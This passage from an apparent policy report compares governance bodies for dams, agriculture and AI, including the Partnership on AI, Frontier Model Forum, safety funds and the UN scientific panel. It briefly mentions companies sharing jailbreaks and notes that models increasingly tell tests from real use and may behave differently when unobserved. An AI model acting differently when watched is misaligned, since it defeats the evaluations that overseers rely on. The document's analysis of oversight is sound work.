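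The commission budgeted for just under $10 million, and its accounts to April 2001 show income of $9.4 million. The accounts list 14 public donors individually and group the companies, foundations and campaign organisations by type. The largest donor, the UN Environment Programme, gave about 15%, the World Bank gave 12%, and all the companies together gave 10%. The carmakers closed their diesel institute by leaving it, but no single donor could have closed the commission that way. Its funding sources caused no public dispute, even though every side was watching the commission closely.

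The staff had to raise the money as they went along, however, which delayed some of the research. A few donors also wanted something in return. The Inter-American Development Bank, for example, which paid for part of the survey of dams, picked the consultants and added its own questions. All 11 national governments that gave money were rich, while most future dams would be in poorer countries. Officials in those countries later suspected that the North was imposing standards it had never followed itself.

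### Who held the evidence

The commission paid for eight detailed case studies, from the Grand Coulee Dam in the United States to the Kariba Dam between Zambia and Zimbabwe, and for 17 reviews of disputed subjects such as resettlement and the alternatives to dams. It also surveyed 125 dams, short of its target of 150. People from all sides met twice for each case study, first to comment on the questions and then to comment on the draft. The public could also send in evidence. According to edie's *Nelson Mandela and World Commission on Dams launch ‘landmark’ report*, the commission received more than 900 submissions from 79 countries, and 1,400 people took part in its regional consultations in Sri Lanka, Brazil, Egypt and Vietnam.

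The dams' owners held much of the data. Governments and utilities let the commission publish individual figures for only 50 of the 125 dams in the survey. In Thailand, the case study found that the Pak Mun Dam failed to pay for itself and damaged fishing far more than anyone had foreseen. The World Bank and the Thai electricity authority, which had backed the dam, replied that the researchers had used the wrong economic model, but they never shared the models they preferred. An AI company could dismiss an outside test of its system in the same way, so a forum would do well to obtain each party's method before the study starts.

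Governments could also keep the commission out. Its first regional hearing was planned for Bhopal, and Patkar had arranged for the commissioners to visit the Narmada valley. The Indian government withdrew permission four days beforehand, and the hearing moved to Sri Lanka. China had about 22,000 of the world's 45,000 large dams but refused to release basic data on them or allow a full case study. Its commissioner, Shen Guoyi, formally resigned in early 2000, citing poor health, and the government did not respond to a request for a replacement. The commission's secretary-general, Achim Steiner, became a full member, which brought the number of signatures back to twelve.

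### How the commissioners agreed

At the first meeting, a commissioner who worked with displaced people showed photographs of terrible conditions at a resettlement site. Another commissioner ran a company that was supplying equipment to the dam that had displaced the people there. Asmal dealt with such divisions through "sufficient consensus", a method the African National Congress had used to build coalitions. The commissioners settled what they could and put difficult issues aside for later. Unlike the climate panel, they allowed no single member a veto.

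The commissioners also put off defining a successful dam, which they probably could not have agreed on. They spent most of their two years visiting dams, hearing the same witnesses and reading the same studies. Meeting people who had lost their homes reportedly moved one engineer deeply. By the end, the commissioners had put so much into the commission that none of them wanted to be responsible for its failure.

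The commission wrote its report in secret. Drafts circulated among the commissioners and staff about 30 times, but the forum saw none of them, although some members had expected at least an interim summary. Several commissioners feared that sharing one would reopen the bargaining. Some people in industry first heard about the finished report from journalists asking for comment, while campaigners already had a leaked copy. Dubash and colleagues accept that the final text had to be kept secret but think that sharing an interim version would have made the reaction to the report less hostile.

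### The findings and one reservation

Nelson Mandela launched the report in London in November 2000. It credited dams with an "important and significant contribution to human development", but found that in too many cases they had done unacceptable and often unnecessary harm to people and the environment. The 81 dams with usable cost figures ran over budget by an average of 56%. Irrigation dams tended to miss their physical and economic targets. Hydropower dams came closer to theirs, but still tended to generate less electricity than planned.

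The commission found that dams had displaced 40 to 80 million people and left most of them poorer. Bosshard repeated this finding ten years later in *The right course for rivers*, in defence of the commission. The wide range suggests that governments had kept poor counts of the people they moved. The commissioners wrote that planners should in future identify everyone whose rights a project might affect, including those who had not chosen to bear its risks, and negotiate with them. They turned these recommendations into 26 guidelines.

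Patkar signed the report but added a comment describing dams as a symptom of an "unjust and destructive dominant development model" that the commission had not properly confronted. The only reservation was that the report did not go far enough, and neither industry commissioner dissented. Pearce, reviewing the report in *The tide turns on nature's 'master'*, called it important because of who had written it.

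### Why the agreement did not travel

The World Bank's president congratulated the commission at the launch. Bank staff then asked officials in seven borrowing countries about the report. The officials liked the commission's general values but refused any new conditions on loans. The Bank had invited hardly any government officials to Gland, but it now deferred to the governments and decided to treat the report as a "valuable reference" rather than a set of rules.

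India's water officials called the data misleading and complained that the commission cared about people who lost land to a dam but forgot the much larger number who depended on the dam's water. China disliked the emphasis on negotiated decisions. Nepal said its laws already contained most of what the commission wanted, and Ethiopia objected that the case studies covered dams that were too old.

Three international associations of dam builders, hydropower companies and irrigation engineers raised the more serious objection that the commission had not worked out what would have happened without the dams. Cost overruns and missed targets show that planners promised too much. But a dam can fall short of its plans and still leave a region better off than it would have been without it, and comparing promises with results is not enough to tell whether it did.

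Others were more welcoming. The African Development Bank said it would build the recommendations into its own guidelines, and the Asian Development Bank explained how it planned to close the gaps between its own rules and the commission's. The Swedish construction company Skanska promised to try to follow the recommendations. Most international campaign groups wanted public lenders to adopt them immediately, though Philip Williams, the founder of International Rivers Network, called the report "an unacceptable compromise" because it did not reject large dams altogether.

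The commissioners had joined as individuals, so they had no power to commit anyone else. They had also changed their minds together over two years, while their colleagues outside the commission had not. The commissioners from campaign groups consulted their allies before each meeting, and those allies mostly backed the report. Industry organised similar consultation only late in the process, and most of the industry side was disappointed with the result. Campaigners also found more to like in the report, so consultation can explain only part of the difference. The commission had already dissolved when the objections came in, and nobody had the authority to amend the text in return for wider support.

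### Whether it failed

The commission largely failed to fulfil its mandate. It was supposed to produce internationally acceptable standards, but China and India, two of the largest dam-building countries, rejected them. The World Bank returned to large dams with a strategy it adopted in 2003, and construction later revived in many countries. The earlier slump in construction was not the result of the commission's work either, because it had begun before the commission first met.

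But parts of the report did reach law and practice. A 2004 European Union directive let companies use carbon credits from foreign hydropower projects above 20 megawatts only if the projects respected relevant international criteria, including the commission's. The scientific panel of the Ramsar Convention, the international wetlands treaty, summarised the recommendations for member governments in *The Report of the World Commission on Dams (WCD) and its relevance* (2002). The hydropower industry's association, which had criticised the report, later developed its own procedures for assessing whether a dam was sustainable.

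In *Reflections on the WCD as a Mechanism of Global Governance*, Dubash (2010) argues that such commissions are better at spreading norms than at making global rules, and that few other bodies give poor and powerless people a credible voice in debates of this kind. The record supports the first claim. But ideas about rights and consent were already spreading through development policy, so it is hard to measure how much the commission contributed.

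A similar commission on AI might get companies and critics to agree on which tests a model should undergo before release. It could not make a company run them, and if it dissolved after two years, it could not check whether the tests still suited newer models. It would also be harder to fill. Patkar could bring in other movements because they already trusted the Narmada campaign, but people who fear extinction from AI and people who consider that fear a distraction share no such representative.

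### A walkout from the agricultural assessment

The World Bank and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization soon tried a larger exercise with about 400 experts, the International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD), which ended in 2008. Its governing bureau included companies, campaign groups and governments. Governments also approved its summaries, so it had the official backing that the dams commission lacked.

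A few months before the end, the biotechnology companies Monsanto and Syngenta withdrew. They thought the drafts gave too much weight to the risks of genetically modified crops and too little to their benefits. In April 2008, 58 governments approved the summary of the main report, but the United States, Canada and Australia did not fully approve it.

The companies' departure was consistent both with supporters' claim that they left because they were losing the argument and with opponents' claim that the remaining authors drove them out. By leaving, the companies lost their influence over the final wording, but they also avoided having to explain away an agreement. Dam builders who attacked the commission's report had to contend with the fact that Veltrop and Lindahl had signed it, while Monsanto could say it had never accepted the assessment.

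Campaigners can also walk out, as a civil society group later did from an AI partnership. A forum cannot prevent this, but its members could agree at the start that anyone who leaves will state in writing which passages they dispute, and that those who remain will publish a reply. Readers could then judge whether the objections are sound.

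## The Partnership on AI, the Frontier Model Forum and pooled safety funds

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership on AI in 2020, about a year after joining. The Partnership was an early attempt by AI companies to share a forum with their critics. The companies have since paid for an association that only developers can join, and for research funds that combine their money with money from governments and foundations.

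### Equal seats on the board

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and Apple soon joined them. Its bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profit organisations. According to the Partnership's *Transparency and Governance*, the six companies initially funded it with multi-year grants and took six board seats, and six people from civil society, universities and philanthropy took the others. The directors approve the overall strategy but do not decide what any project concludes. The companies' main contributions go into general funds, so that no company can fund a favourite programme.

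Companies supplied 53% of the Partnership's income in 2025 and philanthropies 47%, according to the Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). Its tax return, *Form 990 (2024)* (2026), lists total revenue of about $9.0 million for the previous year. If the 2025 total was similar, the companies together gave a little under $5 million. That is a small expense for them, but the Partnership would lose half its income if they left. Foundation money reduces the companies' share of the funding, but it doesn't balance their money as the Environmental Protection Agency's balanced the carmakers', because foundations have no opposing interest that would make them watch the companies closely.

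A gift from Microsoft brought the company closer to the Partnership on AI's agenda than the Partnership's rule about general funds would suggest. In December 2024 the Partnership on AI (2024) announced that Microsoft was paying to set up a council of experts, whose advice would inform the agenda. The gift honoured Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and the Partnership's first chair, who received an award from the Partnership at the same event. The Partnership named 13 council members the next year, including one employee each from Microsoft and OpenAI, and presented the council as a way to strengthen its independence. The topics from a planning meeting included AI's environmental impact and job losses, so the gift does not seem to have kept awkward subjects off the list.

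### Bail software and facial recognition

Two early disputes give better evidence of whether the companies influenced the Partnership's conclusions. One was about software that some courts use when deciding whom to jail before trial. The software estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. In late 2018, after California passed a law expanding its use, the Partnership's staff drafted a statement.

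*The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019) is an essay by a former graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, which was a member of the Partnership. The researcher recalls complaining, with three colleagues, that the draft treated bias in the software as a technical fault that better data could fix. They thought courts should not use the software at all, and urged the lab's director, Joichi Ito, to withdraw the lab from the Partnership. Ito agreed in private that the Partnership's staff "water down stuff we try to say", but the lab stayed.

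The published version was tougher than this account of the draft suggests. The Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* set out ten requirements that the software largely failed to meet, and advised courts not to detain anyone because of a score alone. It also urged legislators to compare the software with other possible reforms as well as with judges' existing decisions, a comparison that a purely technical report would have left out. Between 30 and 40 partner organisations contributed text or suggestions.

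According to the Intercept essay, none of the Partnership's major companies sold this software for pretrial decisions, which is a reason not to be too impressed. Amazon and Microsoft did sell facial recognition, and several members, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had led or supported campaigns to ban it. According to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020), the Partnership published an educational guide to the technology but took no position on its use. Terah Lyons, then its executive director, said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most impact. Lyons also said it had done no research on how AI helps technology companies concentrate power. A congressional subcommittee had just concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, all early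 funders of the Partnership, were monopolies.

The Partnership therefore criticised a product that its main funders did not sell, stayed neutral on one that two of them did sell, and did not address their market power. Three topics are too few to prove that the companies steered it. A body that seeks consensus also tends to say nothing when its members disagree, whoever funds it. But if disagreement is enough to silence it, a company can protect a product by disagreeing, without pressuring the staff.

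### Why Access Now left

Access Now wrote in its resignation letter that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership, and that it had not seen the Partnership change the companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. It did not accuse the companies of censoring anything. It also wanted outright bans on some technologies, including facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and accepted that the Partnership would never produce anything in line with that position.

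By then the Partnership had more than 100 members, and over half were non-profit, civic or human rights groups. More seats for civil society would not have solved the problem, because the companies could listen to everyone and still do as they liked. Lyons replied that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years and that changing an industry took time. As evidence of progress, Lyons cited Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a contest to detect deepfakes (realistic fabricated video or audio), but declined to name the organisations involved in the Partnership's work on fairness and transparency. Confidentiality may have helped get the companies talking, but it also made the claim of progress hard to check.

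The quarrel was partly about the Partnership's purpose. No forum built around dialogue could have satisfied a group that wanted a ban, and the companies would probably have left a forum that endorsed one. But Access Now also complained about the companies' behaviour, and the companies could have responded to that without accepting a ban, by agreeing to answer recommendations in writing and explain which ones they rejected.

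The human rights groups Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch are also missing from the list of partners in the Partnership's 2025 annual report, although VentureBeat named them as members in 2020. They may have left for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of staff time. The report still lists the ACLU and the AI Now Institute, a frequent critic of the industry, as well as all six original corporate funders.

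### The Partnership after ten years

*Progress Through Partnership*, the Partnership on AI's own history, measures the organisation's influence mostly by who has adopted or cited its work. In 2022 Google DeepMind adopted its recommendations on hiring the workers who label and check training data, and Meta cited its advice on responsible publication when it released a language model. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, has collected more than 1,000 reports of AI failures. A 2023 framework for synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video made or altered by AI, led 18 organisations to submit case studies on their practice. The Partnership also contributed to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and it says that conversations among its members led to an industry coalition on recording where digital media come from.

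These are real outputs, and the incident database is useful even to people who never deal with the Partnership. But when a company adopts a guideline, outsiders can't tell whether the guideline changed the company's behavior or described what the company already planned to do.

Two projects announced in July 2026 might help with that. The Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) describes a public tracker where organisations will report their actions, and an annual report on whether those actions produce results. A working group with members from outside the Partnership will guide the method. This comes close to what Access Now found lacking in 2020, provided the annual report names any funder whose promises produced no results. The Partnership also conceded that meetings on AI governance, including its own, are often too expensive for civil society groups and people from poorer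 countries.

The Partnership on AI now has more than 150 partners in over 20 countries. In March 2026, Jatin Aythora of the BBC became its chair after the term of Apple's Jerremy Holland ended. In May, it received $500,000 from Humanity AI, a philanthropic initiative (Partnership on AI, 2026). Both changes slightly reduce the technology companies' influence. However, its latest annual report does not list Anthropic as a partner, so one of the leading frontier companies is outside the industry's broadest forum.

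### An association of developers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum's executive director listed the same six members in testimony to a US congressional subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026). Governments and critics cannot join. Its members also do not include xAI or any Chinese developer, so the forum does not represent the whole industry.

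In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists these as vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards); threats, such as attempts to break into a model or manipulate it; and worrying capabilities, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The companies' experts and lawyers had spent about a year defining what members could share, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols.

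A mixed forum would struggle to do this. Suppose one company finds a prompt that makes its model explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and suspects that it will work on other companies' models. It can warn five security teams in confidence, and they can fix their models before anyone exploits the flaw. If it told 150 partner organisations, someone would probably leak the prompt, and the companies would also reveal their weaknesses to people who campaign against them. An association can therefore share some safety information that a mixed forum would never receive.

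Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging how well the exchange works. In *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a commenter on an AI safety forum points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot see how the association will enforce it, "if at all". The commenter is still glad the association exists and suggests that companies might use it to share safety research they are unwilling to publish.

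The association's original mandate was to build a channel between industry, civil society and government, but the 2025 agreement covers only the member companies. In a paper on incident reporting, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) says that a developer may also voluntarily brief officials about a new capability or the early results of its own tests, and asks for clearer legal protections for companies that share information. When briefings are voluntary, the company decides what officials hear, so an official who learns of one dangerous capability cannot tell whether the company has found others.

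The members' commercial interests can also influence what they share. The blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the association in April 2026 to detect Chinese competitors that train models on the American models' answers. Such copying is a safety problem because it can produce a powerful model without the original's safeguards, but it also takes customers from the members.

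An association of companies cannot claim that its findings are independent, or that it speaks for the people its members' products affect. The Frontier Model Forum is fairly open about this and describes itself as "industry-supported". The tobacco companies, by contrast, presented the Council for Tobacco Research as a source of independent science.

Three of the six members now want a body with more authority. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory organisation, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. According to The Intercept essay, a hedge fund manager had suggested the same model to Ito for social media companies years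 earlier, insisting that the financial body was not an industry group but "just paid for by industry". The distinction has some merit, because brokers have to belong to the financial body, which can fine or expel them, and a government regulator supervises it. If AI companies could leave the new body whenever they liked, it would have little more power over them than the Frontier Model Forum has.

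### The AI Safety Fund changes hands

In late 2023 the Frontier Model Forum's founders also set up the AI Safety Fund to support research outside their own companies. It started with more than $10 million from the four companies and from philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in AI companies. According to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the money was mainly for new ways to test models for dangerous capabilities.

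The founders thus openly chose the fund's subject. They needed help with it, and a grantee who built a good test for dangerous biological knowledge could embarrass a company. But the fund was not meant for studies of whether companies should build such models or how the models affect workers.

To keep the donors out of grant decisions, the founders hired the Meridian Institute, a non-profit, to run the fund with an advisory committee that included outside experts. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* called Meridian the fund's "independent administrator". In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing. The Forum now manages the fund directly, according to its *AI Safety Fund*. The fund has made two rounds of grants. Reviewers picked the second group from more than 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund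 Grantees*.

This could happen without anyone intending to weaken the fund's independence, because the fund's separation from its donors depended on a contractor. When the contractor closed, the donors' own association was the obvious replacement. Two rounds of grants are too few to tell whether company money has affected the results. Any attempt should treat the grants made under Meridian separately from any that the association makes on its own.

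### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a larger fund called the Alignment Project, which supports research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The institute lists government funders from Britain, Canada and Australia, companies including OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and philanthropic backers. Each grant can be up to £1 million.

On 20 February 2026 the UK government announced that OpenAI was adding £5.6 million and that Microsoft would also contribute, bringing the total to about £27 million (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). OpenAI's share was roughly a fifth. The first 60 grants, to projects in eight countries, were announced the same day. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions.

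The institute oversees the choice of projects. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports OpenAI's assurance that its money would pay for more of the approved projects and not influence which ones were approved. This is believable because the institute must have assessed most of the applications before OpenAI's gift became public, although private talks may have begun earlier. The companies' involvement evidently did not exclude a critic of their approach, since one grant went to LawZero, a non-profit whose scientific director, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has proposed an alternative to the autonomous agents that OpenAI and its rivals are building.

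The fund's subject still suits its sponsors. A company that sells AI wants the AI to follow instructions, and alignment research may help. The British government has its own interest, and presented the gift as a way to encourage public confidence in AI while it brings the technology into public services. A fund for alignment research does not cover the questions of people who think that governments should slow AI down, or that the main problem is the power of the companies.

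The institute also tests OpenAI's models for dangerous capabilities, so a company it examines now helps pay for one of its main programmes. The money goes to outside researchers, not the testers, which limits the conflict. But Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) links the gifts to questions about digital sovereignty, or how far Britain can run its own technology policy while relying on foreign companies. The institute also gives the researchers computing power and mentoring, so its staff have a stake in their success. The Health Effects Institute handles this problem with separate selection and review committees.

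### Rating the funders' products

Sponsors risk more when they fund a body that grades their products. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit known for advising parents on films and games, launched the Youth AI Safety Institute in May 2026 to test how safe AI products are for children and teenagers. Duffy reports in *Child safety lab launching 'independent crash testing' for AI tools* that the institute starts with an annual budget of $20 million. That is more than twice the Partnership on AI's income in 2024. The backers include Anthropic, Pinterest, the OpenAI Foundation (the non-profit that controls OpenAI), the Walton Family Foundation and several financiers.

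Common Sense Media says that funders have no say in the institute's research and that the institute has complete editorial independence over what it publishes. Common Sense Media also discloses on the institute's website that "some of our funders make AI products that we test". However, the website's list of funders gives no amounts, so readers cannot tell how much the institute would lose if one of them left.

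Common Sense Media's ratings so far show no simple link to its funding. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* reports that it rated two funders' products, OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 as "high risk" and Anthropic's Claude as "moderate risk". It also rated a Google product for schools "high risk" and xAI's chatbot Grok "unacceptable", and neither of those companies is on the list of funders. But Common Sense Media had assessed the main chatbots before it launched the institute, so these ratings are better evidence of its earlier practice than of how the new funding will affect it.

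In January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) and OpenAI merged two competing ballot proposals in California into one measure on children's use of AI. It would require companies to check users' ages and prevent chatbots from making children emotionally dependent on them. Common Sense Media wrote the combined text, and working with OpenAI may well have been the best way to get protections passed. Four months later, the OpenAI Foundation was among the new institute's first backers. That same month, Common Sense Media's *Leaders Gather for Inaugural Copenhagen Youth AI Summit* (2026) introduced the institute to Europe at a summit in Copenhagen, where the listed leaders included the chief executive of Pinterest and the head of Britain's communications regulator. If ChatGPT's rating now improves, some people will attribute the change to the alliance, even if OpenAI has made the product safer.

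The institute tests products that the public can already use, which gives it one advantage over any body that studies unreleased models. A company can't withhold ChatGPT from a tester who can open an account. Companies update their models so often that a rating may soon be out of date. But if the institute publishes its test questions, scoring rules and test dates, a university with no OpenAI funding could repeat the tests within days and compare the scores.

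## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel on AI

Governments have set up two efforts to summarise the science of AI: the International AI Safety Report, begun in 2023, and a United Nations scientific panel, established in 2025. Both assess existing research, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, but governments do not approve their texts line by line. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel.

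### The report begun at Bletchley

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. With the support of 28 countries and the European Union, it commissioned a report on what scientists know about the risks of the most advanced systems, and Bengio led the work. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) points out that Britain set the report's procedures by itself and gave Bengio, as chair, full editorial control. The paper came out of a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and an AI governance group at Oxford.

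The second edition, published in February 2026, describes a similar arrangement (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 30 writers jointly had full discretion over the contents, but the chair had "ultimate responsibility". The secretariat had 14 people, nine from Britain's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The British government owns the copyright.

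Britain has interests of its own as host. Its AI minister wrote in a foreword that the report would help build trust and "enable adoption" of AI, and the same institute runs the Alignment Project, to which OpenAI and Microsoft contribute. The writers control the text, so these interests need not affect it. But the report started with only a one-year mandate. Pouget and colleagues wanted it to have a permanent home and long-term funding, yet two years later it still relied on Britain.

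Outside specialists read early drafts of each chapter. The full draft then goes to companies, civil society groups, a group of senior researchers and a panel of advisers nominated by governments. Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as did about 30 civil society organisations. The writers consider the comments and use them "where appropriate". The climate panel publishes its review comments and the replies to them, but the writers' description of their own process does not mention doing this. Unless the comments and replies are published, outsiders can't tell what changes a company asked for or whether the writers agreed to them.

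The government nominees give only technical feedback. For the interim version they could also record a dissent, and Ireland's nominee published a short one calling the tone "excessively negative". Publishing a dissent is an easy way to handle disagreement. Readers could see the objection, and it didn't delay the report or remove anything from it.

The published list of nominators for the 2026 report has 29 countries, including China, India, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD. The United States is not on it. American companies reviewed the draft and many of the writers work at American universities, so the country's industry and academics were more involved in the report than its government was.

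Pouget and colleagues give the main reasons for not involving governments in the wording. Officials who help draft a report are more likely to accept it, but they slow it down and may weaken it, especially where the evidence is uncertain and drafters must estimate how likely a future event is. The 2026 edition includes scenarios and forecasts of AI progress up to 2030, and delegates from 29 countries would have struggled to agree on these in time for an annual report. The drawback, as with Bommasani's plan for NeurIPS, is that no government has committed itself to the findings.

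### Acting before the evidence is in

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) aims to help policymakers with an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

In 2025 several developers had to decide whether to release new models when they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would give meaningful help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon. They released the models with extra safeguards. Waiting for better tests might not have settled the question, because models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and a model that behaves well in a test may not behave well elsewhere.

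The UN panel took up the same idea, citing the Safety Report, but the summary of the panel's report stresses only the danger that evidence will arrive too late. The omission matters to people who think the risks are exaggerated, because they mainly worry that governments will adopt bad rules and be stuck with them. Neither body can say how much evidence is enough, because that depends on how people weigh needless restrictions against preventable disasters.

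The 2026 edition also covers less than its predecessor. It focuses on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly because the UN panel was expected to cover such subjects. Critics who care most about harms AI already causes therefore have less reason to read it.

### Forty experts and a recorded vote

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025, through resolution A/RES/79/325. The panel must publish an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not recommend policies, and it can add short "thematic briefs" on urgent subjects. Its remit excludes military uses of AI, including autonomous weapons.

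More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call for members of the UN scientific panel on AI, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The secretary-general, António Guterres, chose 40 of them for their expertise. He also took account of region, sex and discipline, and gave "due consideration" to governments' nominations. No country may have more than two members. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government.

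The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026. The United States objected strongly to the panel's creation and asked for a recorded vote, as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports. The list passed by 117 votes to two, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The panel still includes two Americans, along with two Chinese members, a Russian and an Iranian. Members don't represent their governments, so a hostile government cannot withdraw its experts, but having Americans on the panel doesn't oblige the American government to listen to it.

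Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* how governments argued over the panel's independence. The bloc wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel, so that they could give it some guidance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Everyone agreed more readily that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for such companies in the United States.

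The governments could not agree on detailed rules, so they passed a vague resolution and left the UN panel to write its own rules. The climate panel's member governments decide its rules on conflicts of interest, review and approval, whereas the UN panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must draft its rules and apply them. This protects the panel from governments, but it lets the panel's leaders decide how they will be held accountable.

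### Money, interests and staff

The panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from a technology fortune. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the panel has not disclosed how much each donor gave, whether in cash or in kind, or on what conditions. They stress that this is not evidence of capture. Like all but a few people in this field, the critics have ties to declare themselves. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the critique, has taken grants from the Omidyar Network. Both facts appear at the foot of the article, so readers can take them into account.

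Members of the UN panel must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, but the panel's first report did not include their declarations. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps them confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish its members' declarations and have a committee review them, with rules on when a member must stand aside.

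The gap became more awkward in September 2026, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged that the panel had close links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties are common in AI research and may not have influenced anything. But published declarations would have let the panel disclose the ties itself, leaving less for a newspaper to expose.

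The secretariat is also disputed. According to Oweke, governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run it and preferred to draw on several UN agencies. The office coordinates it anyway, with staff from other agencies. The people who help draft and edit the reports answer to the panel on substance and to the United Nations University on administration, and the UN states that it does not review or approve the findings. This reasonably safeguards the text, but the office can still affect the panel's work through its budget and logistics.

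### A consensus in six weeks

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. They met in person once, for three days, and online more than 60 times, and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Ressa said they had written it in about a month and a half.

In this report the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns that capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It also describes how concentrated control of the technology is, with the United States holding about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. Other chapters cover health, jobs, elections, children and the thousands of languages that AI systems handle badly.

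Some of the panel's most useful passages are about what isn't known. The panel could not say whether AI's gains on particular tasks would speed up growth across whole economies, or how employment would change. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, but found little evidence of whether they work.

At a United Nations press conference, Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. She described it as the minimum on which all the members agreed. The report's disclaimer is weaker. It refers only to a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point, so readers can't tell which findings all 40 accept and which a few doubt. The panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, and a short note of dissent,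 like Ireland's in 2024, would have served that purpose.

Tucker and colleagues make the related complaint that the panel's claims about capabilities rest heavily on figures from developers or groups close to them, even though the panel itself warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own products. The panel had little choice, since companies hold most of the data, but it could have marked which figures came from sources with a commercial interest.

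### The dialogue in Geneva

The resolution that established the panel also established the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of all UN member states with companies, academics and civil society. The panel presents its annual report there. The Dialogue cannot regulate or enforce decisions. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the next meeting is due in New York in May 2027.

The UN separates science from policy so that scientists can describe the problem and governments can decide what to do about it. When a reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release, Bengio replied that recommendations would make the panel's work political and damage its ability to supply evidence. Ressa said this restraint made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila". The Health Effects Institute stays out of policy for much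 the same reason.

The line was harder to keep in practice. Guterres introduced the report by telling governments "do not wait", then left the room out of respect for the panel's independence. The report says that existing meetings between developers, governments and scientists are too partial and ad hoc, and calls a UN-based platform "one promising option". The wording is mild, but the panel, which makes no recommendations, was speaking well of its parent organisation. The panel also offers to take on new tasks set by member states, so governments may come to influence what it studies, though they have no say over its findings.

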